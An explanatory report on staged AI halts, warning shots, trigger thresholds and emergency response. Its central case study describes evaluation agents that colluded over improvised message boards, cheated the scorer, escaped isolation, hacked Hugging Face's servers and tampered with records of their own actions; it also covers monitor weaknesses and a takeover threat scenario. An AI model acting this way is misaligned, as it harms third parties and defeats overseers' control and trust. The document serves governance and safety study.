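# Staged responses to AI emergencies: emergency measures, short-term pauses and long-term moratoria

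## The three stages of a halt

In AI governance, a halt is a coordinated stop to the development and deployment of AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. A halt might be needed within hours, for example if an AI system had copied itself out of its developer's computers and was gathering resources elsewhere. But a lasting worldwide ban would take governments years to set up, because it needs treaties, inspectors and a way to track specialised computer chips.

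Two AI companies provide recent examples of action at the faster speed. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The same day, it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both for every customer. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, responders must pause suspicious activity by an AI agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Arms control has been much slower. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a case of working verification, the methods by which parties to an agreement check that the others are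 keeping it, but notes that such regimes took decades to build.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) addresses the problem by dividing the halt into three stages. This would let governments respond to an emergency with whatever means they have, then stop the work that could cause another, and use that pause to prepare a ban that can last. Barnett and Scher are members of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI.

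| Stage | Aim | Duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute risk mitigation | Contain an AI system that poses an immediate danger | No set length; until the danger has passed | Wherever the system runs, which may take several governments |
| Short-term pause | Stop dangerous work while governments build lasting arrangements | Months to years | Possibly one country at first; with a small lead, the US and China together |
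| Long-term moratorium | Give researchers time to solve the safety problems, and society time to adapt | Years, decades or longer | Worldwide |

Which countries the pause must cover depends on the lead, the time a rival would need to match the leading developer's present capabilities. If American companies are far enough ahead of Chinese ones, the US government could stop its own developers and negotiate while their rivals catch up. With a small lead or none, the pause would have to include China from the start. Barnett and Scher do not expect a purely domestic halt to remain stable, because other countries would eventually build dangerous systems of their own, so the moratorium has to be worldwide.

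A halt in its third year could be either a pause or a moratorium, so purpose distinguishes the two better than length does. During the pause, negotiators settle what an agreement prohibits, engineers work out how each side can check the other, and legislatures create the bodies that will enforce the rules. During the moratorium, governments rely on those arrangements while researchers work on the science. If governments had halted AI development for five years and were still arguing about inspections, they would still be in the pause.

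A halt begins with acute risk mitigation only if an emergency comes first, and governments could decide to stop before any AI system has threatened anyone. An emergency might persuade them to stop by serving as a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that makes a much larger danger plain to those who could act. But MIRI's *Summary* of the scheme, published in April 2026, cautions that nobody can count on such a warning before a calamity. The same summary describes a short-term pause enacted "with the intention of acute risk mitigation", so the boundary between containing a danger and pausing development is less sharp than the table suggests, and one order might do both.

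Barnett and Scher insist that containment alone is not enough. Many people who would never support a moratorium support emergency measures, because these impose little burden until they are needed. But shutting down one rogue system leaves every developer free to train another, with no better understanding of why the first went wrong.

### What a halt would stop

Developers train modern AI models rather than writing them line by line. In pre-training, the model processes vast amounts of text and other data while the training software adjusts it to predict that data better. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks and kinds of behaviour. Inference means running the finished model, whether to answer a question or to carry out a week's work. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run it. All of these activities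 use compute, which refers to both the specialised chips and the amount of calculation done on them.

A halt that stopped only pre-training would still allow much progress. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works towards an answer. For this reason Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat the powers to restrict training, post-training and inference as separate capacities. Which matters most depends on when the halt begins. Once a dangerous model exists, a limit on training comes too late for that model, and authorities have to control who runs it and for what.

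Compute is the usual point of control for all three stages. Few companies can make the chips, officials can count them, and large collections of them are hard to hide. But Anthropic considers training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos, because their inputs also have ordinary uses, and Barnett and Scher concede that inspectors may struggle to tell dangerous work from harmless work on the same machines. They add that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs, so a limit that is adequate at the start of a halt may be too loose ten years later.

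The use of AI in AI research complicates a halt further. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The company wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point, although Claude had by then written more than 80% of the code being added to its codebase. Barnett and colleagues fear a feedback loop in which better systems speed up the research that produces better systems, leaving the world less time to prepare. This loop would make a halt more urgent and also affect its design. Where models do the research, running a model is a way of developing the next one, so a halt that did not restrict inference would not stop development.

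### The off switch

Barnett and Scher mainly ask that humanity preserve the option to halt. They do not expect governments to begin a halt now, and they acknowledge that the consensus and political will for one do not exist. They call the option an off switch, by which they mean the technical, legal and institutional means to carry out a halt, built before anyone needs them. A legitimate authority, such as the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, could use the switch to stop dangerous AI development and deployment everywhere, for decades if necessary. The switch might have several levels, so that the authority could respond to human misuse of a model with narrower measures than it would use against an AI system acting on its own.

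An off switch in MIRI's sense would consist mostly of records, inspectors, legal powers and a chain of command. MIRI's Malo Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "branding is hard" and that building an off switch does not mean shutting down all AI development, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Axios points out that the most capable systems run across many computers, with no single plug to pull.

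Some of this could start at once. When Barnett, Scher and Abecassis graded the possible components in July 2025, they found no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments or periodically inspecting data centres. Chips that report their own location or enforce rules about their own use received the lowest grade, meaning that no working prototype existed. Barnett and Scher list the detailed design of the off switch among their most important open questions, and admit that plans for one do not yet have a concrete goal. MIRI's estimate that construction could take years is therefore for a system that nobody has fully designed.

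The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, proposes a much smaller measure. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. Each company would have to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after a serious incident, for example one in which a system's unintended conduct had killed ten people. These steps all act on existing systems. The bill's list does not include stopping the training of new ones or a way for other countries to join. The bill would serve acute risk mitigation and would be at most one component of an off switch.

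Its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, does share MIRI's reason for building early. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he wrote. He argues that in June 2026 Washington had to improvise against Anthropic's models with an export control, a trade instrument not designed for AI emergencies.

That episode also helps distinguish a halt from other interventions described in similar words. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, a newsletter from the same month, identified the order as the first time the administration had made an AI company restrict access to one of its models. The order was a short ban on two products. Anthropic's other models stayed available, its competitors carried on, and the company restored Fable 5 at the end of June, after the government had relaxed the controls, as Bove (2026) reported in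 *Fortune*.

A company can also stop part of its own work. The Stack reported that OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning of new models for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try things and rewarding good results. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks, but the pause applied to only one developer and one kind of training.

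A slowdown deliberately reduces the rate of development, so dangerous capabilities arrive later than they otherwise would, whereas a halt prevents them from arriving until someone lifts it. A slowdown preserves some of the benefits of useful systems that a halt would forgo. But it requires agreement on how much to slow down, while a halt requires only a line between permitted and prohibited work, which is itself hard to draw. Anthropic has asked for the option of either. It expects that it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but doubts that stopping alone would achieve much beyond changing who leads.

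### The premise and its critics

The scheme rests on Barnett and Scher's belief that if developers build superintelligence (AI much better than human experts at practically every intellectual task) in the near future, the likely result is catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. They expect AI systems to surpass people across many domains, and competition to push companies to let these systems pursue long-term goals with little supervision. They also argue that researchers do not know how to inspect the goals a system acquires in training or how to give it the goals they want, and that learning to do so may take decades. Humanity would therefore share the world with AI systems that are more capable than people and have goals people did not choose.

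Critics can dispute this argument at several points, most of which Barnett and Scher list in an appendix on disagreements: how soon such systems will arrive, how hard it is to shape their goals, and whether defensive technology could keep up with offensive uses. The Internet Governance Project (2026) has published research disputing an idea closely tied to the premise, that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought progress could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate dramatically before 2030. Four months later, Anthropic had seen no sign of slowing in any capability it could measure, but it too left the outcome open. Self-improving models might find solutions to the safety problem that people had missed, or small faults might compound across generations until people lost control.

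Some reasons for building an off switch hold whoever is right about superintelligence. Tracking chips and requiring companies to guard their model weights make it harder for a terrorist group to obtain a capable model, which it could use to develop a biological weapon. The same measures limit proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to more states and groups. They could also calm relations between great powers. A government that suspects a rival of secretly building a decisive military advantage has a reason to race or to attack, and inspections would give it a way to check.

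These reasons support building the switch much more strongly than leaving it off for decades. Someone worried only about terrorism could accept continued development if weights were secure and access to the most dangerous models were controlled. The case for a long-term moratorium depends on the premise being true, or at least substantially probable.

Barnett and Scher compare the halt with three other courses. In a US National Project, the US government would race to build superintelligence first and use it to control AI development everywhere. Under Light-Touch, which MIRI still considered close to the actual situation in April 2026, companies make the main decisions and governments interfere little. Under Threat of Sabotage, great powers keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to wreck one another's projects. Barnett and Scher rate each course for the risk of loss of control, misuse,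 war and lock-in, meaning a lasting bad order such as a global dictatorship. They rate the halt as low risk on everything except lock-in, which they rate as middling because they accept that central control of compute invites authoritarian abuse. They rate the National Project as high risk on everything except misuse, Light-Touch as high risk on loss of control and misuse, and Threat of Sabotage as high risk on war. These ratings are their own judgements, and those for loss of control depend heavily on their premise. A reader who thinks superintelligence can be controlled would still have to answer the high ratings for war and lock-in before preferring the National Project. Barnett and Scher also acknowledge that the halt is difficult to implement, delays the benefits of AI, and is "not a complete strategy", because stopping does not settle how development should continue afterwards.

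## Warning shots and the decision to act

Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to need a warning shot before they begin a halt. The warning shot need not hurt anyone. For example, when scientists reported a hole in the Antarctic ozone layer in 1985, governments felt obliged to solve a problem that had been only a hypothesis for eleven years.

For a warning shot to lead to a halt, it has to come early enough for a response to make a difference. Decision-makers then have to recognize it as a sign of a larger danger, although it will often be easier to see it as a fault in one product. They also have to respond in proportion to that danger, which may be far greater than the harm the event caused. If an AI system breaks out of a test environment and its developer only repairs the hole and restarts the test, the larger danger remains unaddressed.

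### Which events could work

Researchers in AI governance have listed conditions for predicting which events would succeed as warning shots. People must feel the event's effects, and it must happen too suddenly for them to get used to it gradually. It must also surprise them, because an event they fully expected gives them no reason to reconsider their views. They must blame AI for it and want less AI development as a result, whereas many disasters create demand for better technology. Finally, someone must have a workable policy ready.

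An AI-assisted pandemic would be noticed, but investigators might never establish that AI had helped design the pathogen. They still have not settled the origins of COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza. An AI company's records might show who had asked its model for help, but only if the company had kept them, connected them to the outbreak and chosen to disclose the connection. Even with proof of AI's role, governments would probably use AI in the medical response and to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so the disaster could speed up AI development. A severe pandemic would also exhaust the governments that were supposed to respond.

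Military uses of AI are unlikely to turn the people closest to them against the technology. About 80,000 US personnel use the Maven Smart System, which applies AI to sensor data to find targets, and its abilities have grown gradually over several years. If new software let one drone defeat ten, a rival government would be more likely to want the software than a treaty. Footage of armed robots confronting a crowd would shock people more, but they might blame the police force or the manufacturer. Soldiers also have reason to welcome robots, which Ukraine's General Staff credits with reducing casualties by up to 30%.

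Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure are the most likely of these events, since attackers have already carried them out without AI. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline did no physical damage and never reached the pipeline's controls, but it caused fuel shortages across the southeastern United States and prompted a White House response. Disruption to daily life seems to affect the response more than technical sophistication does. However, people already expect cyberattacks, and the obvious remedy for those that use AI is to use it for defence too.

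The researchers conclude that quite plausibly no warning shot will produce an adequate response, and that governments should not wait for one. This judgement is about future events, so it is worth checking against past shocks.

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about 140,000 people left the area and US regulators tightened their rules, but countries signed no new agreement. The harm had not crossed a border, and Americans could correct the failures at home. In 1986, fallout from Chernobyl reached Scandinavia and Germany, and states concluded two binding conventions within five months, one on early notification of accidents and one on assistance. They could move that quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had technical experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Severity alone does not explain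 the difference in response, since the Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same maximum rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

In the ozone case, most of the preparation for a treaty came before the discovery of the ozone hole. Chemists proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, and the chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation for a decade. By the time scientists found the hole, the UN Environment Programme had built a framework for negotiations, and the manufacturer DuPont had developed substitutes it could sell at a profit. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. COVID-19 did far more visible harm, yet the pandemic treaty of 2025 took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct enforcement power and does not include the United States.

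The successful cases have five things in common: an institution able to bring the parties together, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with compatible interests, and a solution ready to use. A few famous cases cannot prove that these conditions are the ones that matter, but AI falls short on most of them. It has no counterpart to the IAEA, harm is often hard to trace to a particular system, and the United States and China are rivals in the technology. After ChatGPT's release in 2022 alarmed governments, their summit at Bletchley Park in Britain produced a non-binding declaration.

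### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of AI agents while running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well AI models can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Most of the agents involved in the incident ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. OpenAI had also removed some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

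Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service and found ways to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what they did next. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. The agents divided up the work, followed coordinators and urged one another to run experiments that could ruin their own results but would help the group. On 11 July hundreds of them began attacking Hugging Face because they hoped its platform would hold clues about how the test was scored. They ran commands on dozens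 of the company's servers and copied private data.

The effort was pointless even for its intended purpose. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained it, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't do this.

METR's report found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. People had at first thought there were one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and some later accounts give 533. The 533 are the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, which METR looked at separately to see how readily agents joined in. More than 90% of them did, but the figure still includes some agents that never attacked, and it leaves out around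 200 attackers that had found the board more recently.

OpenAI had several opportunities to see the danger earlier. It acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and their message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop, according to OpenAI's longer technical report. By 4 July the agents' activity had crashed the shared service. This time the responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, closed the known gaps and allowed testing to resume on 7 July. The agents had a new message board by the next day.

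The response in early July met the first of the three conditions for a warning but failed the second, because staff saw the event but treated it as a fault in one piece of software. According to OpenAI, those leading the response did not grasp the significance of agents communicating with one another. The company also had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. People may also have given earlier warnings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

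The attack died down before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at once. METR suspects some external process killed them, but could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI recognised its role, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Meanwhile, agents kept gaining access to OpenAI's own research systems until an alert on 19 July led to an investigation. OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July, announced its involvement the next day, and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

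### Two readings of the incident

OpenAI and METR both published their reports on 26 August and broadly agree on what happened, but they differ on what motivated the agents. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary cause. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, since they already had a way to produce the answers. OpenAI also describes this preoccupation with the scorer, so the reports differ partly in emphasis.

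METR and OpenAI also differ in how much weight they give to concealment. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained disguised commands. These commands were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI's summary identifies four patterns behind the incident: cheating for a higher score, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Tampering with records is not among them. OpenAI gives more attention to the agents that refused to join, some of which called the attack unethical in their reasoning.

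Part of the difference comes from what OpenAI and the outside investigators could each examine. They agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response. Six of the questions closely match ones METR had published earlier, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misconduct. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower window of 7 to 13 July, which is the period METR mostly studied. OpenAI could test the safeguards itself, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

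METR's evidence also has a weakness, which is that an AI model did most of the reading. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol because they had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. METR caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators.

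OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, writes that the attack feels more than halfway from the simple cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier to an AI takeover. Cotra expects that within six more months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such agents could recruit later, stronger models and weaken the systems meant to catch them. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, and Cotra doubts that the next group will be as easy to detect.

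The two readings call for different responses. If missing safeguards were the main cause, OpenAI can largely prevent a repeat by applying the safeguards it already has. If the incident is part of a trend towards larger and more deceptive groups of agents, today's safeguards may not work on next year's models. OpenAI measured its hundredfold figure on current models under known conditions. Cotra's "more than 50%" is an impression, but Cotra had read more of the evidence than almost anyone else outside OpenAI.

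### What followed

The best documented consequences were at OpenAI. The company paused some of its training and now requires monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with tools. It has also set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI presents these changes as a response to the incident, although it cites the abilities of Astra, its next model at the time, as a separate reason for stronger safeguards.

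The incident quickly drew attention in Washington. On 22 July, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*, reported calls for regulation and for other ways of testing advanced models. A day later, Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, reported that the White House was monitoring the incident.

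Other incidents soon made it harder to treat OpenAI's as unique. METR mentions incidents in which other companies' agents improvised message boards. It also refers to a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cybersecurity testing. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a testing incident. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

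On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), developers of the most advanced models are to have four layers of control: their own monitoring of the models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor that assesses it again, and an independent board committee that oversees all of this. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.

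The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours slowing frontier development, called it only "a start". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. None of these measures stops development, and the Accord binds no other country. Three days after the signing, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

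It is uncertain how far the Hugging Face attack led to the Accord. The clause on hacking closely fits the incident. Mascellino connects it to disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Basu describes the Accord as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. But neither quotes an official citing the attack as the reason. The evidence supports a link between the Accord and the series of incidents as a whole, including the attack.

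The attack had some of the features of an effective warning. Its cause was clear, because OpenAI admitted responsibility, and it surprised even specialists. But hardly anyone felt its effects. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its services, and the public learned the full scale of the attack five weeks after the first announcement. Audits and monitoring are a proportionate response if the attack showed that safeguards were missing, but a very small one if it showed that a takeover was approaching.

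### The trigger as a calculation

Officials who learn of such an incident have to decide what to do before anyone knows how serious the danger is. A simple model shows what their decision depends on. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, r the share of it that acting would remove, L the loss if the danger is real and nobody acts, and C the cost of acting. On average, acting pays when

p × r × L > C

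Suppose that stopping the most advanced AI development for one month does 1 unit of harm, that the loss would be 1,000 units if the danger is real, and that the stop would remove a fifth of the danger. The stop is then worthwhile if p, the probability that the danger is real, is greater than 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1,000), or 0.5%. An official who puts that probability at only about 1% should still order the stop.

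These inputs are invented, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about them. Someone who sets the loss at a million units, because it includes human extinction, gets a threshold of 0.0005%, so low that almost any rumour would justify a halt. Critics of a halt can instead dispute r, the share of the danger it removes. If rivals carry on, a halt might remove only 1% of the danger, which would raise the threshold to 10%. If it gave the lead to a less careful developer, r would be negative, and a halt would not be justified at any value of p.

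The threshold also changes with the length of the stop. The table assumes that each month costs another unit.

| Length of stop | Cost (C) | Share of danger removed (r) | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| One year | 12 | 0.2 | 6% |
| One year, put to good use | 12 | 0.4 | 3% |
| Ten years | 120 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Ten years, put to good use | 120 | 0.8 | 15% |

If r, the share of the danger that a stop removes, stays at 0.2, a stop of more than 200 months loses more than it saves even when the danger is certain. A stop that long is justified only if it removes more of the danger, for example because researchers use the time to learn how to control the systems. So a moratorium needs stronger evidence than a brief stop does, and a reason to believe that the extra years will reduce the danger further.

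This gives officials a reason to begin with a short stop, even when they suspect that a long one may be necessary. Suppose they put the chance of a real danger at 5%. A ten-year stop with r at 0.8 would save 40 units on average but lose 120, so they should not order it. They could instead stop for a month and investigate. Assume that investigators recognise a real danger 80% of the time, and wrongly report one 10% of the time when there is none. A positive finding raises the chance of danger from 5% to about 30%, twice the level at which a ten-year stop becomes worthwhile. A negative finding lowers it to about 1%, and development can resume. Ordering the long stop only after a positive finding yields an average gain of about 15 units after subtracting the loss from the month of investigation, even if the month itself removes none of the danger.

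However, if officials would restart development regardless of the findings, the pause's only benefit would be a month of protection. The investigators also need enough time. METR's team finished its last visit to OpenAI on 16 August, 26 days after the company's announcement, and according to Cotra, the team discovered the efforts to alter records on its second-to-last day.

At a threshold of 0.5%, officials would stop development 200 times for every real danger. In the model, these stops break even, because together they lose 200 units and the one justified stop saves 200. But companies and voters would probably lose patience long before the 200th stop and be less willing to comply the next time. If each false alarm does 2 units of damage to later responses, acting is worthwhile only when 200p exceeds 1 + 2(1 − p), and the threshold triples to about 1.5%. The damage could also accumulate.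 If every false alarm cut r by a tenth, the threshold would rise from 0.5% to about 1.4% after ten false alarms and 4.1% after twenty.

Setting the threshold too high is also risky, because people grow used to incidents that would once have alarmed them. Agreeing in advance on a yes-or-no trigger could help. In experiments, people found climate change more urgent when shown whether a lake had frozen each winter than when shown a curve of rising temperatures. An AI developer could similarly agree to stop a test whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had grounds to stop in late May, about six weeks before the attack.

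### Whether to wait for a warning

People who think governments should act before a warning shot can point to several ways that waiting for one could fail. A warning shot may never come, or may come when businesses and governments already depend so heavily on AI systems that stopping them seems worse than the danger. The companies best placed to notice one also have the most to lose by reporting it. METR's investigators admit that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. If Cotra is right, future agents may also hide the evidence. An off switch takes years to build, so a government that starts after a warning shot will have to respond with whatever it already has.

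The reply is that governments may not act at all without a shock. Barnett and Scher concede that the political will for a halt does not exist, and industry lobbyists successfully opposed the ozone hypothesis for a decade before anyone found the hole. Suppose, in the terms of the model, that a government acting today, with little public support and no foreign partners, could remove 1% of the danger, while one acting after a shock could remove 20%. Waiting then removes more danger on average if the chance of a timely shock that people understand is above 5%. Someone who accepted those figures would have good reason to delay the halt itself.

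That reasoning does not justify delaying the preparations. A frightened government would not remove 20% of the danger if it had no record of where the chips were, no trained inspectors and no legal power to stop anyone. Preparing costs much less than halting, takes less political will, and lets governments do more if a shock comes. Diplomats had already built the framework for an ozone treaty when scientists found the hole, and they finished the treaty within about two years. After the incidents of summer 2026, Washington had no comparable agreement ready to finish, and the companies agreed to audits and board committees.

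## Acute risk mitigation

Acute risk mitigation begins when someone notices that an AI system may pose an immediate danger, and ends when responders have good grounds to think they have contained it. In between, they have to confirm the danger, bring in people with the authority to act, find the computers running the system and shut it down. They also have to stop it from spreading, keep essential services going and preserve evidence of what happened. Responders will often do several of these at once. A company might cut off a suspicious agent within half an hour and then need weeks to find out what it was doing.

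The catalogue that Barnett and colleagues published in 2025 mostly covers halts that governments plan in advance. A short appendix addresses emergencies, such as a rogue AI running in a data centre or a malicious group using an AI system for a large cyberattack. It lists measures for finding a system, limiting its spread, shutting it down and protecting infrastructure. It includes little on how responders would decide to use them.

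### From alarm to decision

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for RAND, a US research organisation, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. They found that early warning depends mostly on developers, who test models before release and monitor them afterwards, with little checking by outsiders. A model may behave differently in a test than in use. If a developer publishes a model's weights, there may be nobody monitoring the copies that other people download and modify.

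Monitoring also misses some misconduct. According to Axios, Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times against each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught 8 of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. Anthropic has since patched some of them. The monitoring could miss a higher or lower share of real misconduct than it did in the test, but a lack of alarms is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

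Once an alarm goes off, responders need to know whether the cause is a model acting on its own, a person misusing it or an ordinary software fault. Suspending one account may stop a criminal, but it does little about a model that behaves the same way for every user. In the exercise behind RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US national security officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as a key need because the international response depended on who or what was responsible. A government that blamed a rival state for such an attack might retaliate against a fellow victim. Attribution can be slow even between two companies in the same country. In July 2026, OpenAI recognised its own agents as the intruders a week after Hugging Face had locked out the last of them.

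Responders do not always have to wait for an answer before acting. OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes a pause the default, which is sensible when pausing loses only some computing time. The company eventually wants the most severe problems to trigger a shutdown with no human involved. Switching off a model that hospitals or banks rely on is far more disruptive, so responders would want better evidence and senior approval first.

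Somani and colleagues also found that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and that AI companies' published safety frameworks do not agree on how to escalate one. Without a threshold, whoever is on call has to judge whether an odd event justifies waking an executive or calling the government. OpenAI's staff faced that choice in June 2026 and let the test continue. The RAND team recommends that developers write down and rehearse escalation procedures, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers.

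The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, contains something close to a set of thresholds. It counts ten deaths, or $100 million of economic damage from a system's unintended conduct, as a serious incident. It also counts some events whether or not they hurt anyone, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

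However, the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test. Most of the agents also ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, while the bill applies to technology that a company makes available to others. OpenAI could have argued on either ground that no such incident had occurred, although the agents had by then left the test environment. If Congress wants the thresholds to cover a repeat of that attack, it will have to include unreleased models.

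### Finding the system and stopping it

To shut a system down, responders first have to find the hardware it runs on. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing the system through its IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. The address leads investigators to an internet provider or a data centre, and so to someone who can act. Watermarks, hidden patterns that a developer builds into a model's output, could help show that a particular model wrote a message.

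Operators can stop an AI system at several levels. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a customer's entire account. It also blocks the agent's credentials, such as passwords and access keys. MuleSoft says its stop orders work even when an agent tries to get round them. If software controls fail, the operator of a data centre can disconnect the machines or cut their power. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed that advanced chips should need a valid licence to run, so that authorities could stop them by withholding it. The think tank says existing versions of this technology would need hardening against sophisticated attacks.

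Limiting a rogue AI's spread means denying it new computers to run on and the money to pay for them. Barnett and colleagues propose that cloud computing companies, online financial services and freelance work platforms check that each customer is a real, identified person. They also propose that security teams look for flaws in important software before an emergency, and that governments run publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with the AI. Except for the publicity campaigns, these measures have to be in place beforehand, since a bank, for example, cannot verify millions of customers overnight.

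The appendix recommends circuit breakers for essential services. Stock exchanges already use them to suspend trading when prices fall too far too fast. Similar fail-safes could stop a disturbance in one part of a power grid or supply chain from spreading. Shutting down a model may also endanger services if a hospital or water company depends on it. The Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security consider this risk when it writes its rules. One of the milder measures the Act lists is moving such operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

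The bill is also more specific about evidence. A company that received a shutdown order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did). It would then confirm that it had carried out the order, and the department would check by audit or on-site inspection. Preserving evidence can conflict with acting quickly, because cutting the power erases a computer's working memory. Responders who fear immediate harm should cut the power anyway, but they should not wipe the disks until someone has copied them, because they will need the records to find out where else the system went.

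### Three cases

How well these measures work depends mostly on where the system is running.

| | One data centre | Data centres in several countries | Ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding it | The operator can search its own machines | Cloud companies and governments have to share records | Owners may not know it is there |
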